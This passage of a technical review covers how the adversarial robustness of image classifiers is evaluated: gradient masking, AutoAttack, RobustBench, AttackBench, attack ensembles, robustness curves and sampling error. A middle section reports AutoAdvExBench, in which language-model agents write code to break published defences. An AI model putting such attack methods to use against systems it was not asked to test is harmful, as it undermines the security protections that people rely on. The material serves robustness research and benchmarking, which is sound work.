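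The corrections changed the ranking of defences as well as their scores. The network with the highest published CIFAR-10 accuracy, 68.7%, was less robust than Mądry's, which had a published accuracy of 47.04%.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 passes and left out FAB, because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change undoes them. They measured lower accuracy than published in all nine evaluations, and the difference was more than 10 points in seven.

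### How much AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack can be checked directly on one MNIST network, because its developers had proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. This is an excellent result, but the network had been trained to make such proofs easy.

AutoAttack was less effective against k-winners-take-all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a network with this defence in *RobustBench*, which presents a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. They noticed that Square Attack left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the gradient attacks did, a warning sign of masked gradients. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16% accuracy on another network with the same defence, which suggests that an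 attack designed for the defence could have lowered accuracy further.

AutoAttack corrected most of the original overestimate, but the accuracy it reported was still too high. It now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reach, so that the evaluator knows to try an adaptive attack.

*AutoAE*, the method in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), searches for better combinations of AutoAttack's components. Guo and colleagues studied losses in which the gradient of one term overwhelms that of the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Their Margin Decomposition attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, according to Talluri's review, which doesn't give the size of the improvements.

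### Newer cases: TRADES and diffusion models

In 2025, Li and colleagues re-examined TRADES, a defence that many researchers had considered safe, or at least promising. They found that it can mask gradients under certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term. This does not make every TRADES network suspect, since the one in Croce and Hein's study lost only 3.35 points under AutoAttack. But evaluators cannot assume that a network has useful gradients just because a well-known method produced it. Li and colleagues propose checking how close the attack has come to a point where no small step would raise the loss.

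Kassis and colleagues re-examined diffusion-based purification, which adds random noise to the input and uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. According to *Auto-ART*, earlier evaluations had used incorrect gradients and tested each image with only one random purification. When Kassis and colleagues used correct gradients, supplied by their DiffBreak software, and sampled properly, the apparent robustness collapsed. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with a tool called DiffHammer.

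A single purification is a poor test because the result varies from one purification to the next. If an adversarial image fools the defence in half of all purifications, a single test will record the defence as robust half the time, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can purify the image several times and take a majority vote, but Kassis and colleagues broke that version too.

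PixelDefend had failed in much the same way seven years earlier. Like the newer defence, it cleaned the image with a generative model, and its developers thought an attack through the whole procedure was impractical. The newer defence is harder to test correctly, because it combines a long computation with randomness and each attempt takes a lot of computing. *RobustBench* excludes randomised defences and those that run an optimisation on each input, because no standard attack works reliably on them.

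### AI agents as attackers

Most defences will never be properly re-examined if adaptive attacks always need an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could carry out these attacks instead. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and found 211 suitable ones. They got only 46 of these running after a few hours' work on each, and the rest often failed because their code depended on outdated software. The 46 defences gave 51 implementations, to which they added 24 simplified defences from a course for people learning to evaluate robustness.

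The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and can write and run programs. It works through four stages: running the defence, obtaining a gradient, taking one sign step and finally running an iterative attack such as PGD. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its value on unperturbed images. The best agent on real code, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

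| Stage completed | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Obtaining a gradient | 22 |
| Successful one-step attack | 13 |
| Successful iterative attack | 11 |

The agent therefore failed on twenty defences before it had a working model to attack. This was mostly a software problem, and no agent succeeded on any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The same agent succeeded on 13 of the 24 simplified course defences. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of those 24, but only six or nine of the real defences (the paper gives both counts).

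At the last stage, the agents never worked out how to fix a defence's gradients when they pointed in a useless direction. Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues mainly contributed this kind of diagnosis in the cases above. Even giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not improve its success rate much.

These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Coding ability was already improving very quickly. The best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year. Better coding alone should remove many of the failures in the first two stages. Running an agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so even a modest success rate makes it worthwhile. Because the benchmark used simplified versions of some defences, success on it does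 not always refute the published claim.

### Which defences get re-examined

The failure rates in these studies differ widely. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they tested, Athalye and colleagues at least partly broke seven of nine, and Croce and Hein lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on 13 of 49 networks. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose what to attack.

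Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose defences that they expected to fail, and added adversarial training, which they expected to hold up. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences before they knew the results, and they reported every case. But they wanted a variety of ideas, so when two defences seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they included only one. *AutoAdvExBench* likewise reduces dozens of variants of adversarial training to a few entries. Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defence from one conference, so their choice did not depend on which defences they suspected would fail. However, nine papers are a small sample, and reviewers probably favour new mechanisms over refinements of an old one.

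The rate of 13 out of 13 therefore estimates how often an unusual new mechanism fails, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an ordinary adversarially trained network. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's networks by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on MNIST. Uesato and colleagues looked for hidden masking in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured 51% accuracy with SPSA and 47% with PGD. SPSA found an error that PGD had missed on just 0.2% of the images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training and lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

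Defences that add another component to adversarial training can still lose much of their reported robustness when re-examined. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all both proved far less robust than plain adversarial training. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 52.8% to 26.3% under AutoAttack. In other cases, the defence loses only the gain attributed to the added component. Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it, and its developers reported that this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 42.5% to about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the network's accuracy without blending.

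## Comparisons of attacks under equal query budgets

Papers that introduce an attack nearly always find that it beats older ones, but each paper tests under its own conditions. In three of the trials described earlier, C&W's median ℓ2 distance on Mądry's MNIST network ranged from 2.11 to 4.22.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, blame three inconsistencies for the difficulty of comparing attacks. First, researchers test on different networks and use different measures. Some report the success rate at one radius and others the median distance, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Second, many researchers take their attacks from software libraries, whose versions may differ from the original code. Third, researchers count computation differently. Attacks run for the same number of steps can require different amounts of computation, because some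 use far more queries per step than others.

### A counter around the network

*AttackBench*, a benchmark presented at AAAI 2025, limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image. It tests 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the original code, against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. One network for each data set is undefended, and one of the CIFAR-10 networks is a k-winners-take-all network with masked gradients. The paper reports 815 experiments in total, but the counts it lists add up to 650, with 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet.

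To enforce the limit without changing any attack's code, the benchmark puts the network in a wrapper that counts every forward and backward pass. Once the queries for an image run out, the wrapper returns the correct class on each forward pass and a gradient of zero on each backward pass. The attack can then finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

The wrapper also stores the closest adversarial example that the attack finds, so the benchmark can score that example even if the attack returns only its last point. This makes the comparison of algorithms fairer, but someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get a worse result.

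All attacks use their default settings, except that C&W's search for the weight c must fit within 2,000 queries. Fixed-radius attacks such as PGD use the search over radii described earlier, so they also produce a distance for every image.

### From a robustness curve to a score

Let ρ_a(ε) be the robustness curve that attack a produces on a network. A stronger attack gives a lower curve, so the area under the curve measures how weak the attack is. The benchmark compares this area with that of a reference curve, which uses the smallest distance d* that any attack in the pool found for each image. The area runs up to ε₀, the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero:

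$$A_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_i^{a},\,\varepsilon_0).$$

The second form follows because an image counts as robust until the radius reaches its distance. The area is therefore the average distance, with every distance above ε₀ cut down to ε₀. An attack that finds no errors beyond the images already misclassified leaves the full rectangle ρ(0)ε₀. The optimality score is the part of the rectangle that the attack removes, divided by the part that the reference removes:

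$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}=\frac{\sum_i\max(\varepsilon_0-d_i^{a},\,0)}{\sum_i(\varepsilon_0-d_i^{*})}.$$

The sums include only the images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. A score of 1, or 100%, means the attack matched the best distance on every one of these images.

Suppose two attacks, A and B, find these distances for three correctly classified inputs:

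| | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Input 3 | 0.6 | no error found | 0.6 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 0.6 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| Optimality | 71% | 86% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.25, attack A succeeds on one input and attack B on none. At 0.4, B succeeds on two and A on one. Comparing the attacks at a single radius could favour either one, but the score covers the whole range of radii.

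The example also shows a weakness of the score, since B scores higher than A although it fails completely on the third input. That input has the largest reference distance, so it sets ε₀ and adds zero to both sums. If A had needed a distance of 2 for it instead of 0.6, A would have scored 94% and B 97%. A single very robust image can thus push every score towards 100%, and a difference of one or two points between high scores may reflect a larger difference in the distances.

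To rank the attacks, the benchmark averages each one's score over all the networks for a data set.

### The leading attacks

These are the two highest average scores for each norm:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1% |
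| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2% |

ℓ0 is the only norm under which one attack leads by a wide margin. Auto-PGD did impressively well for an attack that was designed for a fixed radius and had to divide its queries among several radii. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, it beat every attack designed to find minimum distances.

The benchmark's team includes developers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and Rony also co-wrote AdvLib, which supplies many of the best implementations. The common query limit and public code reduce the risk of bias. But default settings favour attacks that work well without tuning, and the ranking does not measure how well each attack could perform with its best settings.

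Almost all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. This fits the earlier evidence for shrinking steps, but this comparison cannot isolate their effect because the attacks differ in many other ways. The fixed-step attacks BIM and PGD still scored 94.6% and 93.2% under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

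Attacks with the same query limit can also differ in running time. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored less than a point higher than PDPGD but took about three times as long. VFGA, the fastest of the leading ℓ0 attacks, stops early and averaged about 400 queries per image on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80.2%. On ImageNet, it found errors for only 63.6% of the images.

The choice of networks can matter as much as the choice of attacks. In the detailed results in *AttackBench*, AdvLib's version of FAB scored between 96.6% and 98.4% under ℓ∞ on four of the CIFAR-10 networks, but only 0.6% on the k-winners-take-all network. Its average over the other four was within one percentage point of Auto-PGD's, but its low score on this one network kept it out of the top five.

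With no limit on perturbation size, FAB still found an adversarial example for 99.9% of the images on that network, but the examples were very far from the original images. This failure is visible in the optimality score but would not be in a success rate measured without a radius.

### Different code for the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more in score than two different attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% with the version in the ART library. The main difference the benchmark's developers found was that ART by default starts the attack from five random points at each radius, while the original starts from one. The ART version therefore uses up its queries before the search reaches the smaller radii. This makes it a poor choice under this query limit but does not show that its algorithm is wrong.

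Auto-PGD's results on ImageNet are harder to explain. *AttackBench* gives AdvLib's version scores of 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97.0% under ℓ∞, but the original only 36.2% and 39.1%. The developers note that AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio by default and the original uses cross-entropy. However, the original was about as good as AdvLib's version under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, so the loss may not fully explain the gap. The paper's table of leading attacks also lists the two versions as performing similarly under ℓ2 on ImageNet, which contradicts the 36.2%.

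Implementations of FMN show a similar spread. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, the original code scored 96.4% and the Foolbox version 48.0%. An evaluator who ran only the Foolbox version would have found much larger distances and might have attributed them to the network's robustness.

The developers also report five programming errors, of which they describe three as crashes:

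- The original Brendel and Bethge code crashes if any image lacks a misclassified starting point.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes during the projection.

Some versions of FAB and C&W compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which is probably a fault. These versions still work, but they waste queries, because subtracting the logits first would require one backward pass instead of two.

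A fault that lets an attack finish with a poor result is more dangerous than a crash, because the evaluator may not notice it. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass and no backward pass. It could therefore succeed only on images that the network already misclassified, which were 5.2% of the images for the undefended network. With one image per batch, the same code succeeded on every image and scored 98.5% under ℓ∞.

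The benchmark also scores this failure incorrectly. An attack that never perturbs an image should have an optimality of zero, but the detailed tables in *AttackBench* list this attack at between 56% and 66% under ℓ∞, depending on the network. The leading attacks' scores are unaffected because those attacks succeed on nearly all images, but scores for implementations with very low success rates are unreliable.

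### Dividing a budget among attacks

No attack in the benchmark reached an average score of 100%, so different attacks must have found the best distances for different images. An ensemble can combine their results, but giving every attack the same number of queries wastes queries, because some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200 and others mostly repeat what a stronger attack has already found.

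In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to divide a fixed budget. Their pool consists of seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and APGDmin. Besides the ordinary run, the pool contains runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for attacks that allow it, five runs from random starting points. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries.

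They first ran the whole pool on 17 training networks and recorded the best distance after every ten queries. A greedy algorithm then built the ensembles from these records. It starts with no attacks and considers every allowed increase in a run's budget, in units of 100 queries. For each one it computes

$$\text{gain per query}=\frac{\bar\xi_{\text{after}}-\bar\xi_{\text{before}}}{\text{queries added}},$$

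where ξ̄ is the ensemble's optimality averaged over the training networks. It makes the increase with the highest gain and repeats this until no useful increase fits the budget.

Suppose that each attack in the three-input example uses 1,000 queries. The algorithm would choose B first, gaining 86 points, and then A, gaining another 14. A third attack with distances of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6 would score 79% on its own, which is more than A. But it would add nothing to B, because B does at least as well on the first two inputs and the third input does not affect the score.

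The algorithm also gave DDN no queries in any of the ℓ2 ensembles, although DDN tied for first place under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in the comparison of single attacks. These ensembles combine ALMA, PDGD and both versions of APGDmin. With a budget of 4,000 queries, ALMA receives 1,000, PDGD 1,400 and APGDmin 1,600.

A greedy choice may not be the best one, since two attacks may be useful together but not separately, but trying every allocation would take far too long. The method also requires a large initial computation that the query budget does not count, because every attack must first run on all the training networks. An evaluator who uses the finished ensembles does not have to repeat this work.

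The algorithm produced ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 queries and resume the same runs later, and the extra queries will either lower the measured distances or leave them unchanged.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks not used in the allocation, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Average optimality on these held-out networks differed by less than 0.4 points from that on the training networks.

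This is good evidence that the allocations carry over to similar networks, but weaker evidence that they carry over to unfamiliar defences, because seven of the 13 held-out networks come from the same paper or code collection as a training network for the same data set. For example, the training set contains one of Singh's ImageNet networks and the held-out set contains two others.

The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack. The optimality scores are averages over the 13 held-out networks.

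| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's optimality | 97.83% | 97.14% | 99.23% |
| Ensemble's optimality, 4,000 queries | 97.83% | 98.83% | 99.29% |
| Ensemble's optimality, 12,000 queries | 98.94% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| Networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack's optimality | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks on which it matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard radius | 10 | 13 | 5 |
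| Average difference in robust accuracy at that radius | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles have their clearest advantage under ℓ2. On one ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, while the 4,000-query ensemble left 16.8% and the 12,000-query ensemble left 15.5%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated this network's robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points.

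Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack led the 12,000-query ensemble by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or two images in a thousand, at the standard radius (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet). The ensemble was strictly better on only one network and tied on four. AutoAttack's largest lead was 0.9 points, on an ImageNet network where it also used fewer queries, averaging 3,244 per image. AutoAttack was designed for this setting, whereas the greedy algorithm chose its allocations to perform well over the whole curve.

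For ℓ0, there is no AutoAttack result for comparison. The 12,000-query ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out networks, measured against the best distances from its own pool.

Unlike the first benchmark, this comparison gives the two sides different query budgets. AutoAttack stops on an image once it finds an error, so it used an average of 192 to 7,006 queries per image, depending on the held-out network. The largest ensemble always has a budget of 12,000. However, AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at only one radius, while the ensemble measures the entire curve of robust accuracy against radius.

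AutoAttack does not return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve of robust accuracy against radius. They ran it at ten radii for each network and drew straight lines between the results. If robust accuracy is 60% at radius 1 and 20% at radius 2, the line gives 40% halfway between them, but the accuracy that AutoAttack would have measured there could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Interpolation makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the real curve is below the line, and stronger where it is above. This could matter most under ℓ∞, where the average scores of AutoAttack and the largest ensemble differ by only about a third of a point. The results at the standard radius are more reliable because they need no interpolation.

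### Errors that the whole pool misses

An optimality of 100% means that no attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation, though a smaller one may exist. If the true minimum distances in the example with three inputs were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, adding an attack that found them to the pool would reduce ε₀ to 0.3. Even though the perturbations found by A and B would be unchanged, A's score would fall from 71% to 33%, B's from 86% to zero, and that of their combination from 100% to 33%.

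Adding a stronger attack can therefore change both the scores and the ranking. *AttackBench* allows for this by storing all the measured distances and recalculating the scores whenever someone submits a new attack, so the old attacks do not have to run again. But recalculation can correct a failure shared by the existing attacks only after somebody finds a better one.

A large pool of attacks offers less protection against error if its members fail for the same reason. The 102 implementations include many versions of the same few attacks, and all of them rely on gradients. If masked gradients cause every implementation to find distances that are too large, the best of them can still score close to 100%.

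The shared failure was small in Marro and Lombardi's comparison with exact distances, but that covered only small networks without masked gradients.

The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains no gradient-free attack either. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain components without usable derivatives. AutoAttack includes one gradient-free attack, Square Attack, which is the strongest of its four attacks on k-winners-take-all. The *Adversarial Frontiers* framework could include gradient-free attacks, because it needs only a distance for each image and a common way to count queries.

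## What leaderboards and robustness curves show

An attack returns a result for each test image, but evaluators usually publish one or two summary numbers. The choice of number can determine which of two classifiers looks more robust.

### One run, three figures

Suppose a minimum-norm attack on two classifiers, A and B, finds these ℓ∞ distances for the same five images, in units of 1/255:

| | A | B |
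|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Image 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Image 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Image 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy at radius 8 | 40% | 20% |
| Median distance | 5 | 6 |

At radius 8, robust accuracy is 40% for A and 20% for B, because two of A's five distances are above 8 but only one of B's is. The robustness curves start at 80% for A, which already misclassifies image 1, and at 100% for B, and they drop by 20 percentage points at every distance above zero. A looks more robust at radius 8, while B has the larger median distance. The two measures disagree because B is ahead or level at every radius below 7, and A is ahead or level from there on. One PGD run at radius 8 would have given only the robust accuracies.

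Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, usually counting only images that the classifier gets right without a perturbation. A gets four images right, and at radius 8 the attack succeeds on two of them, so its success rate is 50%. A's robust accuracy is therefore half of its 80% accuracy on unperturbed images, or 40%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would give 50%, which is too high.

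*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reports both the median distance and the accuracy at 8/255 for eight CIFAR-10 networks, and the two measures sometimes rank the networks differently. Under BIM, an iterative attack similar to PGD, a randomised network had a median distance of 0.018 and an accuracy of 23.5%. A network trained for provable robustness had a smaller median, 0.016, but a higher accuracy, 34.3%. Without an attack, the randomised network was far more accurate, at 86.1% compared with 66.3%, but its accuracy fell further as the radius grew to 8/255.

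Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. They call a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after ten. Such a plot measures the attacker's effort rather than local robustness, since both defences misclassify inputs within the radius.

### RobustBench's rules and leading scores

RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, ranks networks by robust accuracy at one radius. Croce and colleagues took the radii from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that a perturbation should not change an image's true class. Croce's team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on the developers' results. If another attack gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard also lists that figure as the best known robust accuracy.

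The leaderboard's rules exclude randomised defences, defences that run an optimisation on each input, and networks whose input gradient is generally zero, for example because they round the input. BPDA can attack networks with zero gradients, but somebody has to adapt it to each one. Randomised defences can also change their decision on an image between runs, so robust accuracy doesn't mean the same thing for them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to a complete list.

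These were the leading networks in 2026 on the Croce group's list of downloadable models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data set and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Year published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 2023 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 2023 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 2023 |

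Mądry's CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04% and the current leader scores 73.71% on the same test, so adversarial training has improved a great deal. Progress on the leaderboard has since slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞, none newer than 2024.

The two CIFAR-10 rows are not comparable with each other. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 leaderboard's radius.

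The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry shows why the best known figure matters. It is the leading network with the addition of MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. According to RobustBench, AutoAttack gave this version an accuracy of 75.28%, which would have put it first. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse likewise seemed to raise accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an adaptive attack reduced it to 42.25%.

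Later attacks have hardly changed the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. Only four of the 38 entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard have a best known accuracy below their accuracy under AutoAttack, and apart from MeanSparse the largest difference is 0.11 points. The two figures are equal for the other 34, but that may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

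The list of downloadable models can also omit the strongest published network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a large network on DataComp-1B and reports an ImageNet accuracy 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record. That network is not on the list, although its reported gain is far larger than the differences between the leading entries.

### When robustness curves cross

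*Adversarial Frontiers* tests whether a ranking at one radius holds at others. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They measured whole robustness curves with their attack ensembles, and they also ran AutoAttack at a range of radii and ranked the networks at each one. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks changed rank by at least five places across the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks changed rank by at least two places.

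A network can move several places in the ranking with only a small change in accuracy. At the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a difference of 16 images in 1,000 could move a network past four others. The range of radii also includes small ones, where the ranking depends heavily on ordinary accuracy. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard radius.

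Some crossings are large, however. Maini's CIFAR-10 network, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, is 58.9% accurate at the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Wang's network, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, is 70.3% accurate at that radius. Maini's network is more accurate at larger radii, and its average distance over all images is slightly greater, but an evaluation at the standard radius alone would show only Wang's 11-point lead.

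Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to reject weak candidates early. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower the new network's curve further. Stopping there saves two thirds of the computation and is a sound way to predict the result of the full test. They also conclude that the new network is less robust at every radius, but this does not follow, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it below the new network's.

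### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks without choosing a radius, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each curve with that of an ideal defence. For every image, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieved. These distances define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index of a network f is

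$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{\sum_i d_f(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_g d_g(x_i)},$$

where ρ_* is the frontier, ε_max is the radius at which it reaches zero, and g runs over all networks in the pool. As in the optimality score for attacks, each area is a mean distance, here with nothing cut off because no distance exceeds ε_max.

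For the two classifiers with five images, the largest distances are 4, 7, 5, 9 and 14, which add up to 39. A's and B's distances each add up to 30, so both classifiers have an index of 77%, even though B is better at small radii and A at large ones. Scionis and colleagues accept this limitation and advise evaluators to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

The score also depends on which classifiers are in the pool. If a third classifier has a distance of 8 on all five images, the frontier's distances add up to 47, and the index of A and B falls to 64% although neither has changed. Adding a classifier cannot change the order of A and B, because every network's score has the same denominator. Ranking by the index is the same as ranking by mean distance, so a few images with very large distances can strongly affect the ranking.

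A stronger attack can change the ranking of networks, and it can raise a network's index if it lowers the frontier more than the network's own distances. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, when the attack used 12,000 queries instead of 4,000, the index of Maini's network rose from 60.8% to 64.6%, while that of a network from Zhong fell from 60.3% to 56.8% and the network dropped from third place to fourth. The ranking stayed the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set.

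### One network under four norms

Changing the norm has a much larger effect than changing the number of queries. The table gives each network's place among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, with its index in brackets:

| Network and norms used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, ℓ∞ | 13th (36.0%) | 14th (25.5%) | 16th (54.2%) | 1st (87.7%) |
| Rade, ℓ2 | 5th (50.1%) | 2nd (64.1%) | 1st (82.0%) | 12th (54.5%) |
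| Jiang, ℓ1 | 3rd (63.4%) | 1st (81.9%) | 3rd (73.9%) | 16th (43.3%) |
| Zhong, ℓ0 | 1st (72.2%) | 18th (17.3%) | 18th (19.9%) | 18th (13.5%) |
| Maini, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2nd (64.6%) | 3rd (60.0%) | 7th (60.4%) | 15th (45.6%) |

Four of the five networks rank first under the norm used in their training. Gowal's network keeps 66.7% accuracy at the standard ℓ∞ radius but only 7.8% at an ℓ1 radius of 12. The Zhong network that ranks first under ℓ0 has no robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Training against several norms made Maini's network more evenly robust across norms, but it ranks 15th under ℓ∞.

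The ImageNet results are more consistent. All ten networks were trained for ℓ∞ robustness, and three from Singh ranked in the top four under every norm. A network trained for one norm can therefore still rank well under the others, but an evaluator cannot tell whether it does from its ℓ∞ score alone.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Robust accuracy on a sample of images also differs by chance from the accuracy on all images of the same kind. With N independently drawn images and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

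$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.5 points.

A comparison of two networks on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest. Many images are easy or hard for both networks, and these do not affect the difference between their accuracies. Only the images on which exactly one network survives matter. If the first network alone survives on b images and the second alone on c, the difference is (b − c)/N and its standard error is

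$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose two networks have accuracies of 52% and 50% on the same 1,000 images, with 60 images that only the first classifies correctly and 40 that only the second does. The standard error of the two-point difference is 1.0 points. If each network were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points, which is larger than the difference. An evaluator needs both networks' results on each image to calculate the smaller error, and a leaderboard that prints only percentages does not provide them.

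The top two networks on the ImageNet list have accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56% on 5,000 images, a difference of six images. Even if the networks disagreed on only 100 images, the standard error of that difference would be ten images.

In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) measured how much the choice of images affects a ranking. In each of 100 trials, they drew 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images and compared AutoAttack's ranking on that sample with its ranking on the full set. The ranking coefficient averaged 0.907, where 1 would mean identical rankings, with a spread of 0.0256. They conclude that rankings are unstable when the sample is too small.

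Their result may have another explanation. If they ranked the five ImageNet networks from their main experiment and used Spearman's coefficient, swapping two adjacent networks in the ranking gives 0.9. The average and spread would then fit one such swap in 93 of the 100 trials and none in the other seven. Chance should reverse a close pair in at most about half the trials, so a swap this frequent would suggest some other difference between the tests.

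### Shortcuts in a 2026 evaluation

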